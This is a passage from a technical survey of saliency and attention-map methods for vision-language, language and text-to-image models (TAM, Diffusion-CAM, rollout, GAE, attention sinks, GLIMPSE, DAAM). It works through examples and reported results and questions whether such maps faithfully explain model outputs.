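If the map for "fork" is 4 on the fork and 3 on the plate, and the interference map is 0 on the fork and 4 on the plate, then $s=12/16=0.75$. Multiplying the interference map by $s$ gives 0 and 3, and subtracting these values leaves 4 on the fork and 0 on the plate. Finally, a filter sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 window and takes an average weighted toward the middle ranks, so an isolated bright cell nearly disappears.

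The two maps probably overlap because "fork" and "plate" have similar weight vectors, or because the image vectors contain information about both objects. Li and colleagues describe the overlap as interference from earlier words, but that can't be literally true in a causal model that receives the image before the text. Such a model computes the image vectors before it generates any answer, so the word "plate" can't change them.

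The subtraction can also remove a real cause. Suppose the photograph contains a plate but no fork, and the model writes "fork" because forks usually lie beside plates. The map is 0 where a fork would be and 3 on the plate. Subtracting 0.75 × 4 leaves an empty map, so the analyst can't see what led to the mistake.

Li and colleagues tested TAM with Qwen2-VL-2B on 5,000 captioned photographs. For object words, they divided the overlap between the highlighted area and the labelled object by the total area the two cover together. For function words such as "is" and "the", they measured how much of the map stayed dark. The last column combines the two scores.

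| Method | Object words (%) | Function words (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| LayerCAM | 11.4 | 84.9 | 20.2 |
| TAM, subtraction only | 22.4 | 69.0 | 33.8 |
| TAM, filter only | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| TAM, both | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |

LayerCAM handled the two-cell example correctly, but here its object maps match the labels only about half as well as Grad-CAM's. The subtraction alone mainly darkens the maps for function words and hardly improves the object maps. The filter alone improves the object maps more. Replacing TAM's filter with a Gaussian blur gives a combined score of 38.2, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the particular filter.

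The function-word score assumes that function words don't depend on the image. That is doubtful, since a model choosing between "is" and "are" may have to count objects in the image. Shen keeps function words when combining the maps for a whole answer, because their maps are often clean and meaningful.

Li and colleagues say that their scores measure plausibility (agreement with what a person would expect), not faithfulness. They reject tests that alter the image because the model may then write different text. That objection applies only if the model regenerates its answer, so an analyst can avoid it by rescoring the original answer with the altered image.

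### Diffusion-CAM

In a masked-diffusion model, several words can appear in the same denoising step, so TAM's distinction between earlier and later words is no longer clear. Zuo and colleagues designed Diffusion-CAM for these models. Its target is the sum of the final logits of selected answer tokens $\mathcal T$, and it takes the gradient with respect to image features at an earlier step $s$:

$$G_c^{(s)}=\frac{\partial}{\partial A_c^{(s)}}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}z_{\text{final}}[t].$$

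The rest is ordinary Grad-CAM. If $\mathcal T$ includes several words, their evidence ends up in one map.

A pass counts as valid only if the chosen layer's activations still include every image token. In LaViDa, only the first pass is valid, because it processes 579 tokens and the image ends at position 551. The model stores the keys and values for the image and prompt, so each later pass processes only 64 tokens. In logs for 200 images, 200 of 6,600 recorded passes (3 per cent) were valid.

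This rule concerns only what the software keeps available. The model still uses the image in later steps, through the stored keys and values, so the map can't show how the image's influence changes during generation. The map also omits any influence the image has through earlier answer words, because gradients don't pass through the choice of a token.

An analyst can extract attention weights from a diffusion model like LaViDa, which is a transformer and stores keys and values to compute attention. Zuo and colleagues argue that a new method is necessary partly because diffusion models work "without explicit token-wise attention weights", but their own paper contradicts this by attributing some of the noise in the maps to self-attention. LaViDa differs from autoregressive models in that it doesn't have to generate its answer tokens from left to right.

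Four modules then clean up the map:

- A filter like TAM's suppresses isolated bright cells. Its window grows with the number of denoising steps, the variation in the map and the size of the grid.
- A gate leaves the brightest cells alone and lightly smooths the rest. The cut-off lies between the 75th and 90th percentile, depending on the map.
- Background attenuation dims every cell $M$ below a threshold $\tau$ by multiplying it by $\max(0.5,M/\tau)$. With a threshold of 0.4, a cell of 0.3 falls to 0.225 and a cell of 0.1 to 0.05.
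- A debiasing step subtracts activation linked to repeated words, which are mostly function words, and to extreme outliers. It runs only on maps with high variance or a skewed distribution.

Zuo and colleagues compared the results on captioned photographs by overlap, contrast and concentration. Overlap is the same kind of measure as in TAM's object-word test. Contrast is the brightness of the object divided by that of the background, and concentration is the share of all activation that falls on the object. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, with contrast divided by 20.

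| Method | Overlap (%) | Contrast | Concentration (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.9 | 2.04 | 41.9 | 17.4 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 20.0 | 2.18 | 41.2 | 18.1 |
| TAM | 15.2 | 2.51 | 40.1 | 17.6 |
| Diffusion-CAM, no clean-up | 20.1 | 2.19 | 41.4 | 18.2 |
| Filter only | 25.9 | 2.28 | 44.0 | 20.2 |
| Gate only | 21.2 | 2.20 | 47.9 | 18.9 |
| Attenuation only | 21.4 | 2.41 | 42.6 | 19.6 |
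| Debiasing only | 24.1 | 2.29 | 44.3 | 19.8 |
| Diffusion-CAM, all four | 30.1 | 2.58 | 51.4 | 23.0 |

Without its four clean-up modules, Diffusion-CAM is about as good as LLaVA-CAM and barely better than Grad-CAM, so nearly all of its advantage comes from those modules rather than from the way it adapts gradients to diffusion.

### Better localization or better explanations

The modules take 35 milliseconds out of about 4.9 seconds per image, because they never run the model again. They work on the finished map and a few facts about the answer, such as which words repeat, so they can't add information about what the model used. They could make the map more faithful by removing numerical noise, but they could equally make it look more like a typical object, since objects on a good map tend to be compact and brighter than their surroundings.

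All three measures reward the second effect as much as the first, because they count activation outside the labelled object as an error. If a model recognizes a boat partly from the water around it, a faithful map should highlight some of the water, but dimming that water would raise the score. The bright spots in the sky are harder to judge. They don't show where the boat is, but if the model stored information about the scene in those patches and used it, removing the spots hides the vectors that mattered.

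Zuo and colleagues ran one experiment on the model itself. For each of 200 photographs, they fixed four versions of the caption and drew a map for each version. Overlap fell from 23.4 per cent for captions with only content words to 20.9 for the original captions, 19.7 with extra function words and 19.1 with the function words repeated. This supports the idea that function words spread the map out. It also suggests that leaving those words out of the sum of logits would be a simpler remedy than correcting the map afterwards.

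A direct test would cover the regions that each map ranks highest, keep the answer fixed and compare how far the answer's log-probability falls for the raw and the cleaned map. Another would apply the same clean-up to maps from a model with randomized weights, to see whether they also start to look convincing. Zuo and colleagues report only localization. They list as a limitation that the map spreads over the whole scene for words such as "love" or "atmosphere", but the spread-out map is accurate if the model chose the word because of the whole scene.

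## Attention maps in language and vision-language models

An attention map takes the least computation of the five explanations, because the model already produces the weights when it runs. It needs no target score, altered inputs or gradients, and its values contain no sampling error. But an attention weight describes one operation in one head of one layer, while the user wants to know what influenced the answer.

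### A large weight with a small effect

Suppose a causal transformer with two layers and one head processes three tokens, and each token's vector is a single number: 4, 1 and 1. For simplicity, each position's value equals its current number. Each layer has a residual connection, which adds the attention output at each position to the number already there.

In the first layer, the first and third positions attend only to themselves, so their numbers double to 8 and 2. The second position divides its attention equally between the first position and itself, which gives 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. In the second layer, the third position attends to the three positions with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so its final number is 2 + 0.8 + 2.8 + 0.2 = 5.8. The model uses this number to predict the next token.

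A heat map of the second layer shows the highest weight, 0.8, on the second token. But 2 of the 3.5 at that position came from the first token. Traced back to the original tokens, the 5.8 consists of 2.4 from the first, 2.2 from the third and only 1.2 from the second, even though the second has the brightest cell.

The map failed for two reasons. By the second layer, each position holds information from other tokens as well as its own, and most of the third token's contribution travelled through the residual connection, which the map leaves out. Even within one layer, a heavily weighted token can matter little if its value vector is small. A large model repeats this mixing over dozens of layers, each with many attention heads and a feed-forward network after the attention step.

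### The 2019 exchange

In 2019, before most of today's language models existed, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions. They studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer, trained to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, and usually found only a weak correlation. It then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely altered the prediction, and a search often found a very different set that gave nearly the same output. The paper argues that if two very different heat maps go with the same prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

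Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year. They objected that the search chose new weights for each example, while a real model has to produce the weights for all examples from one set of parameters. So they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, and partly succeeded. They also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform. On several datasets these did almost as well as models with learned attention, so those tasks didn't need attention and couldn't be used to test whether it explains predictions.

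In a further test, they transferred the attention weights from a trained model to a simpler network that processes each word separately. This network did better with the original weights than with uniform ones or with weights from the adversarial models. The original weights therefore held information about which words were useful for the task.

The two results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction doesn't determine the attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights can still be informative. Neither paper tested a deep transformer, where relating attention to the input tokens requires combining the weights of many layers.

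### Rollout and gradient-weighted attention

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines the layers by multiplying their attention matrices. It first averages the heads in each layer and then mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection:

$$R=\tilde A^{(L)}\cdots\tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\bigl(A^{(l)}+I\bigr).$$

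In the three-token example, rollout gives the tokens scores of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55. The calculation correctly includes the first token's path through the second position and the residual connection. But it still ranks the first token last, because it does not account for that token's number being four times as large as the others. Rollout also omits the feed-forward networks and weights every head equally.

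Gradients can supply the missing sizes. If a position's value is large and affects the score, the score has a large gradient with respect to the attention weight on that position. Multiplying each weight by its gradient therefore estimates how much the position contributed. Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), published by Hila Chefer and colleagues in 2021, does this before combining the layers:

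$$R=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)},\qquad \bar A^{(l)}=I+\mathbb E_h\bigl[(\nabla A^{(l)})^{+}\odot A^{(l)}\bigr].$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the matrices cell by cell, $+$ sets negative gradients to zero, and $\mathbb E_h$ averages over heads. The second layer's weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become contributions of 0.8, 2.8 and 0.2. Unlike plain rollout, GAE needs a target score, such as the logit of one token.

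In *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, Cui and Fan (2026) object to how GAE multiplies across layers. Attention weights are proportions, so multiplying them gives another proportion. But multiplying them by gradients turns them into contributions in the units of the score. If a model predicts a length in metres, the product of two layers' contributions is in square metres, and GAE adds it to terms in metres.

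This makes the map depend on the choice of units. In the three-token example, GAE gives the first token 5.6 and the second 3.9. If all the tokens' numbers are a thousand times smaller and the attention weights stay the same, the second token scores about 3.5 times as much as the first. In both cases, the first token actually contributes twice as much as the second. Cui and Fan built a similar three-layer model in which multiplying the inputs by 10,000 increases one token's lead over another from about 5 per cent to 79 per cent.

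In practice the contributions are usually tiny, so their products are close to zero. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, a standard vision transformer produced about 2.3 billion gradient-weighted values with a mean of 0.00002, and only 36 of them reached 0.5. Adding the layers without multiplying them gave nearly the same results as GAE in deletion tests. Cui and Fan conclude that GAE works because it is, in effect, a sum over layers.

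That fixes the units but brings back the mixing problem. A plain sum credits the second position's 2.8 to the second token, although most of it came from the first token. Their alternative runs integrated gradients on the inputs to every layer and adds up each position's scores, so it also assumes that a position still represents its original token. They judge it only by how close the attributions come to satisfying completeness, which doesn't test that assumption.

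### Attention sinks in causal models

The weights in each row sum to 1, so a head must assign weight even when no token matches the query. Causal language models typically put it on an attention sink, usually the first token, which every later position can attend to. The sink's key matches nearly every query, but its value is close to zero, so attending to it adds little to the output. The sink still has a function. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2023, found that text quality collapsed when the software discarded the first few tokens to save memory.

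Vision-language models inherit this sink from their language model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured it in ten models. In the Qwen3-VL and InternVL models, a single text token received 62 to 77 per cent of the attention from the question. That token was the first one in models built on Qwen3, and a line break in the system prompt in the one built on Qwen2.5.

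A heat map that includes the sink is therefore almost blank everywhere else. Many plots leave the sink out and rescale the remaining weights. This makes those weights nearly four times as large in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the sink's share is 74 per cent, and a hundred times as large in a head that puts 99 per cent on the sink. As a result, a head that is doing almost nothing can appear to focus on a few words.

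### Sinks in the image

Image tokens can also become sinks, and so can tokens in some image generators. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B put high attention on the same few patches for every word, whether "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches were in the background.

To identify them, Kang and colleagues examined the vectors inside the model. LLaVA-1.5-7B is based on LLaMA-2, whose first token has extremely large values in coordinates 1415 and 2533. The suspicious image patches had large values in the same two coordinates, and patches relevant to the word did not. The test divides the larger of the two by the root mean square of the whole vector:

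$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}x_i^2}}.$$

A token counts as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20, which means one coordinate is at least 20 times the vector's typical size.

Kang and colleagues then stopped the text tokens from attending to these patches. The model's performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random patches caused a clear drop. The sinks also added much less to the text tokens' vectors than other patches did when the calculation included value vectors as well as attention weights. The brightest patches on a heat map could therefore be ones that hardly affect the model's performance.

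Zhang and colleagues tested whether this signature holds for other models. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside the object in question that gets at least 100 times the average attention per image token. In Qwen3-VL, which has about 3,300 tokens per image, a sink therefore gets at least 3 per cent of the attention on the image. Seven of the ten models had strong sinks. The table shows how well six features separated sinks from other image tokens in those seven models, measured by ROC-AUC (0.5 is chance).

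| Feature of the image token | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Large internal vector | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Small value vector | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Small key vector | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Match score that varies little between question tokens | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Key similar to the text sink's key | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Same, after subtracting the average image key | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Only the last feature worked in every model. It is a cosine similarity,

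$$\tilde c_j=\frac{\langle k_j-\bar k,\;k_{\text{sink}}-\bar k\rangle}{\|k_j-\bar k\|\,\|k_{\text{sink}}-\bar k\|},$$

where $k_j$ is the image token's key, $k_{\text{sink}}$ is the text sink's key and $\bar k$ is the average key of the image tokens. Large internal vectors, the kind of sign that Kang and colleagues used, identified sinks in the Qwen3 and Pixtral models but not in Gemma-4. Even an AUC of 0.99 doesn't always pick out the sinks themselves. One per cent of 3,300 tokens is 33, and in Gemma-4 many ordinary tokens scored higher than the sinks.

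An experiment on 20 images showed that the alignment causes the attention. In four models, removing the sink direction from the sinks' keys cut their share of the image attention to zero, while removing a random direction had no effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the keys of eight random image tokens with the text sink's key, those tokens received 91 to 97 per cent of the image attention. Whether a system has visual sinks seems to depend on its language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but use different language models, and their sinks receive 2 and 24 per cent of the image attention respectively.

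### Moving the sinks' keys

Zhang and colleagues then edited the keys at every layer. For each image token with a cosine above 0.5, they set the part of its key along the sink direction to the median for image tokens. They left the rest of the key unchanged, along with the query and the value. The table gives results for six models on V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs.

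| Model | Attention on the text sink (%) | Brightest image token lies on the object (%) | Accuracy (%) | Answers that stayed the same (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 → 67 | 0 → 47 | 73 → 73 | 99 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 → 68 | 0 → 41 | 73 → 73 | 98 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 → 65 | 0 → 72 | 71 → 68 | 94 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 → 51 | 0 → 16 | 50 → 50 | 97 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 63 → 63 | 28 → 23 | 68 → 61 | 81 |
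| Gemma-4-12B | not given | 1 → 0 | 68 → 65 | 85 |

In the first four models, the map changed drastically but the answers hardly changed. The freed attention went back to the text sink. The object in question gained none, and became the brightest part of the image only because the image sinks were no longer brighter. At the layer where they were strongest, those sinks had held 29 to 77 per cent of the image attention but contributed only 3 to 16 per cent of the attention output's magnitude.

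This resembles Jain and Wallace's finding that very different attention weights can accompany the same prediction, but here the cause is known. The weight moved between two kinds of token that both have small value vectors, so the shift had little effect on the output.

The last two rows limit the claim. Qwen3-VL-2B has only weak sinks, and the edit changed ordinary tokens and lowered accuracy by seven points. Restricting the edit to the upper three-quarters of the layers restored the accuracy. In Gemma-4, most layers can attend only to a window of nearby tokens, so the question's tokens can't attend to the text sink and attend to a few image tokens instead. These image tokens have values of normal size, and the model uses them. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images until the whole prompt fitted in the window, a third to a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back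 to the text. Deleting every visual sink from a Gemma-4 heat map would therefore remove tokens that influence the model's output.

Kang and colleagues went further and tried to use the attention that sinks receive. Their method, VAR, moves 60 per cent of the weight on sink tokens in the image and the text to the other image tokens, in proportion to their existing weights. It does this only in heads that already attend mainly to meaningful parts of the image. VAR raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 62.0 to 63.5 per cent on GQA and from 50.0 to 53.7 per cent on VizWiz, two sets of questions about photographs. When they applied the same change to all heads, the model could no longer answer and scored zero on every test.

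That collapse shows that weight on a sink isn't simply spare, because adding weight to ordinary tokens puts their values into the output of heads that had been contributing almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues also forced the freed attention onto the image, which raised attention on the object by up to 2.6 times but didn't improve accuracy. The two results come from different models and tasks, but neither supports the assumption that more attention on the right object means a better answer.

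### Layers that respond to the question

A map averaged over all layers can also hide the part that depends on the question. *SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) compared attention on one photograph of a café for three prompts. Attention in the early and final layers of the language model fell on almost the same patches each time. In the middle layers, it moved to the menu board for a question about the price of an espresso, moved to the clock for a question about the time, and spread over a wider area for a request to describe the photograph.

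To measure this, Song and Yoo took the 5 per cent of image tokens with the most attention in each layer and calculated how much these sets overlapped between prompts. A high overlap doesn't prove that the tokens are empty sinks, since a large sign might matter for many questions. But the results of Zhang and colleagues also suggest that they are. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image token with the most attention lay on the object in 80 per cent of images at the best layer and in none at the layer with the strongest sinks. In the first quarter of the layers, the figure did not exceed 9 per cent for any model.

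For this purpose, choosing the right layer may help more than cleaning the map from the wrong one. But finding the best layer requires labelled objects, and in Pixtral-12B no layer's uncleaned map worked. Song and Yoo don't know why the layers divide in this way.

They also tested whether directing attention to a relevant region affects the answers. They chose the region with CLIP or another image model, then added 5 to the match scores of its tokens and subtracted 2 from the rest. This multiplies the ratio of an attention weight inside the region to one outside it by $e^7$, or about 1,100. When they made this change at a single layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on questions about text in photographs rose from 44.0 to 54.6 per cent. With a random region of the same size, accuracy was 43.1 per cent.

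Large changes to the attention in that layer can therefore influence the answer, but this doesn't mean that the original weights explain the original answer. The chosen layer, layer 24, had the least overlap between prompts. It lies about three-quarters of the way through the model, so "middle layers" is only a rough description.

### GLIMPSE

Shen designed GLIMPSE to explain a whole generated answer from attention weights and gradients. Like GAE, it multiplies each weight by its positive gradient, which should already dim a sink that has a small value. It then adds three kinds of weighting:

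- Heads count for more if their attention coincides with positive gradients.
- Layers count for more if their gradients are large and if they are deep in the model.
- Answer tokens count for more in the image map if the model gave them a high probability and they depend strongly on the prompt.

GLIMPSE also rescales each row to sum to 1 before combining the layers. This turns the products back into proportions, so Cui and Fan's objection about units doesn't apply directly. GLIMPSE takes one backward pass per generated token, far fewer than SHAP would need for a long answer.

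Shen tested it on Qwen2.5-VL 32B with photographs on which people had marked the regions they needed to answer a question. One measure was the rank correlation between each method's map and the human map. For the other two, the deletion and insertion scores, Shen deleted or restored the 30 per cent of patches that the map ranked highest and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

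| Method | Correlation with human maps | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| GAE, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| GAE, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

GLIMPSE clearly beats the other methods, including on the tests that intervene on the image. Rollout does worse than the raw attention it was meant to improve, which fits Shen's view that multiplying many layers amplifies noise. Most surprisingly, the human maps in the last row, which contain no information about the model, predicted which patches affected its answer better than any method that used its internals. On this dataset, a method can apparently score well by finding the object the question is about.

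The preference for deep layers accounts for much of the result. Each layer's depth weight is $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, times that of the layer before, so a layer 20 places deeper counts about 55 times as much before gradients are included. Without this rule, the correlation falls from 0.250 to −0.167. Shen chose the rule in advance and used the scores to set its strength, so it doesn't measure what the model uses. It also favours late layers, where Song and Yoo, studying other models, found attention least sensitive to the prompt. The benchmark also provides little evidence about strong visual sinks, because Shen tested one model, and Zhang and colleagues found almost no such sinks in the Qwen2.5-based system they studied.

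### Cropping from a cleaned map

A cleaned attention map can locate an object without explaining the model's output. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to choose where to zoom in. When the model became uncertain while reasoning, the software cropped the window with the most attention, a third of the image's width and a third of its height, from the original photograph and gave it to the model as a second image.

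On the V\* questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B received a crop, the crop missed the object 78 per cent of the time when it was based on the raw attention map and 10 per cent when it was based on the cleaned one. Across 28 model-benchmark combinations, accuracy rose by 2.9 points with raw maps and 4.1 with cleaned ones. With Qwen3-VL-4B on V\*, the raw map lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and the cleaned one raised it by 2.6. In models without strong attention sinks, the two maps produced nearly the same crops.

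An attention map used for cropping only has to locate a region worth a closer look, and the change in accuracy shows whether it did. The same goes for drawing a box around an object. In both uses, the map can be useful even if the highlighted patches didn't cause the model's first answer. To test whether they did, the analyst must hide the patches and rescore that answer. Even then, a single brightness value per patch can't show that the patch mattered only in combination with the question.

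### Competition among the remaining tokens

Cleaning the sinks out of an attention map also leaves some of their influence in it. In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) studied how the direction of the text sink's key affects attention on ordinary image and question tokens. They first confirmed that the sink attracts attention through its key. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, copying the sink's key to another token raised that token's share of attention from about 0.02 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent, while copying the value had almost no effect.

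Ordinary keys also point partly along this direction or against it. If $u$ is the direction, with length 1, and $k_j^{\perp}$ is the rest of token $j$'s key, the match score for a query $q$ splits into two parts:

$$z_j=c\,q^{\top}k_j^{\perp}+c\,(k_j^{\top}u)(q^{\top}u),$$

where $c$ is the usual scaling factor. Suppose two patches have the same first part, but $k_j^{\top}u$ is 1 for one and −1 for the other, and $c\,q^{\top}u$ is 0.5. Their scores then differ by 1, so the first patch gets $e^1$, or 2.7 times as much attention. Neither patch is a sink, and deleting the sinks from the map leaves this ratio unchanged. Reducing the second part by 30 per cent for every token lowers it to 2.0.

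In four vision-language models, strengthening this component raised attention, on average, to tokens where the component was positive and lowered attention to tokens where it was negative. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect. Shrinking the component in all visible keys also improved answers. On five benchmarks, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained 3.9 points, compared with 2.4 when Zhu and colleagues edited only the sink's key. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 1.5 and 0.6 points respectively, and the two edits worked about equally well on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All the tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, so the effect on long captions or explanations is unknown.

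The text sink comes before the image and the question, so its key is the same for every input. Part of the difference in brightness between two patches on a cleaned map may therefore come from how their keys line up with a direction that doesn't depend on the photograph or the question.

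## Attention maps in image diffusion models

In a text-to-image model, parts of the unfinished picture attend to the prompt, the reverse of a vision-language model, where text tokens attend to a photograph. An attention map for "monkey" is therefore bright wherever that word has a large attention weight. These maps often highlight the right object, but they can also highlight a region when the object isn't in the picture.

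### DAAM and its segmentation test

The U-Net in Stable Diffusion takes in the prompt through cross-attention layers. Each image position supplies a query and each prompt token supplies a key and a value, so every position divides its attention among the tokens. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these weights into one heat map per word. Their method, DAAM, enlarges every attention grid to the size of the image and adds the grids up:

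$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t}\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\tilde A^{(t,l,h)}_k[x,y].$$

Here $\tilde A^{(t,l,h)}_k$ is the enlarged grid of weights for word $k$ from head $h$ in layer $l$ at denoising step $t$. To draw a sharp outline, DAAM keeps the pixels that reach a set fraction of the map's maximum. DAAM uses attention because gradients would need a backward pass for every pixel at every step, and because small changes to a prompt produced very different images in pilot experiments.

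The DAAM paper tested the method as a segmentation tool, comparing its maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects in 100 images generated from everyday photo captions. The average overlap was 60.7 per cent, compared with 71.6 for CLIPSeg, which learned from labelled outlines, and 53.6 for STEGO, a segmentation model trained without labels that, unlike DAAM, didn't have the prompt to work from. With randomly swapped nouns in the captions, DAAM scored 58.3. These were good results for 2022, but they measure where a map is bright, not whether the word caused what is there. The test also covered only nouns whose objects appeared in the image.

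Tang and colleagues came closer to testing influence in an experiment that changed a word while holding the attention weights fixed. For "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. When they changed "rusty" to "wooden", the shed turned wooden too, so the broad map had correctly indicated a broad effect. But the same weights accompanied two different pictures, because the two adjectives have different value vectors, which the map leaves out.

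### What the sum leaves out

Adding up a word's attention over all the steps hides when the word mattered. Suppose one patch gives "dog" a weight of 0.5 in each of the first 5 of 30 steps and 0 afterwards, while another gives it 0.1 in each of the last 25 steps. Both patches total 2.5. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) notes that the final steps don't move objects, so the first patch's attention could have helped to place the dog, but the second's could only have affected details. Tang and colleagues found that every step and layer improved the match with the outlines, which supports adding them up for segmentation but doesn't show that the total explains the image.

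The sum also counts every head equally, however much or little that head changes the picture.

Attention maps are also hard to interpret because the text encoder mixes information between words. In "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the vector for "cat" contains information from "blue". An image patch can therefore get the cat's colour by attending to "cat", and the map for "blue" may be dark over the cat even when the cat is blue. Stable Diffusion also gives a lot of attention to the token that marks the start of the text. Because the encoder is causal, this token's vector contains no information from later words and is the same for every prompt.

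### A map for a missing frog

Chefer and colleagues studied prompts with two subjects, one of which Stable Diffusion often leaves out. In one example, the prompt includes a cat and a frog, but the picture has no frog. The attention map for "cat" highlights the cat, while the map for "frog" highlights unrelated parts of the picture. Chefer and colleagues call such maps "misleading and inaccurate".

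The softmax makes this hard to avoid because it gives every word some weight at every position. Suppose "frog" gets 0.02 at one patch and 0.01 everywhere else. With a cut-off at 40 per cent of the maximum, DAAM marks every patch above 0.008, which is the whole picture. Every word gets an outline under this rule because its brightest pixel always passes. Plots that rescale each map to its own maximum have the same fault. Using one brightness scale for all the words would at least show that the weights for "frog" are tiny. The segmentation test couldn't detect the problem because it excluded missing objects.

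Attend-and-Excite is a method for making the neglected object appear. It averages the 16 × 16 attention maps over layers and heads, drops the start token and rescales the other weights. It then finds the subject with the weakest peak:

$$\mathcal L=\max_{s}\Bigl(1-\max_{i,j}A_t^{s}[i,j]\Bigr).$$

If the peaks are 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 for "frog", the loss is 0.9. The method slightly changes the noisy latent image to lower this loss, but only in the first 25 of 50 steps. In a survey of 65 people, respondents preferred its images in 91 per cent of their answers for two-animal prompts, ordinary Stable Diffusion's in 2 per cent, and other methods' in the rest.

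Attention to a word therefore seems to help its object appear, although altering the latent image may have other effects. Chefer and colleagues describe the new maps as a faithful explanation. Their evidence is again location, since the maps fall on both animals. They also found that a strong peak doesn't guarantee an object. One patch can attend strongly to "frog" when the picture contains only a silhouette that resembles part of a frog, so they blur each map before measuring its peak.

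### Joint attention

Newer image generators replace the U-Net with a transformer that puts text and image tokens in a single sequence. Every token can attend to every other, which divides the attention matrix into four blocks:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}A_{\text{text}\to\text{text}}&A_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}\\[2pt]A_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}&A_{\text{image}\to\text{image}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The arrow points from the attending token to the token it attends to. A DAAM-style word map uses only the lower-left block, but the other three blocks can also carry the prompt's meaning. If one patch gets information about "apple" from the prompt and a second patch gets it from the first, the map for "apple" is dark at the second patch. Because text tokens also attend to the image, the vector at the "apple" position can soon contain information about the picture as well as the word. This second problem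 doesn't arise in the U-Net's cross-attention layers, because the prompt vectors stay the same from layer to layer.

### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

Qwen-Image's text encoder is a vision-language model that takes input in chat format, so the software wraps the prompt in a chat template. After encoding, it discards the template's fixed opening but keeps the five tokens after the prompt, which close the user's turn and open the assistant's. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found that these five tokens are attention sinks, like the ones in language models.

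The five tokens received 76 per cent of the attention from image to text on the 553 short prompts of GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the right objects, colours and counts. On prompts about ten times as long, they received only 29 per cent, though each still got about seven times as much as the average prompt token. Two other generators with chat templates, FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo, had similar sinks on GenEval. Template tokens received 92 per cent of the image-to-text attention in FLUX.2, which keeps 33 of them, and 67 per cent in Krea-2-Turbo.

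At the start, these tokens contain almost nothing about the prompt. When Li and colleagues combined one prompt's words with another prompt's template tokens, the image still matched the words. They also averaged the template vectors over 100 prompts and used the average with 40 other prompts. The new images had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals. A few lost their object or turned into a portrait of a person, which the model also generates from an empty prompt. Stronger guidance fixed most of these images.

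The same template tokens become important inside the network. The next experiments used a single denoising step of a distilled model, mainly with the prompts "An apple" and "A banana". When Li and colleagues stopped the template tokens from attending to the prompt, the model still generated an apple. When they blocked attention from the template tokens to the image instead, the apple disappeared once the mask covered the first two blocks, but masking only the first block had little effect. They conclude that the image tokens take in the prompt's meaning in the first block, the template tokens copy it from the image in the second, and later blocks get it from the template tokens.

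However, one mask removes attention to the two tokens of "An apple" while the other removes attention to the entire image, so some of the damage could come from the second mask being much larger.

Li and colleagues also copied the queries, keys and values of attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. This produced a banana after about 18 per cent of the 1,440 heads when they started with the heads that attended least to the prompt, but not when they started with those that attended most. The result supports the claim that attending to the prompt and determining the object are separate functions. It doesn't show that the object is stored in the template tokens, because each copied head also carried information about the banana at the image positions.

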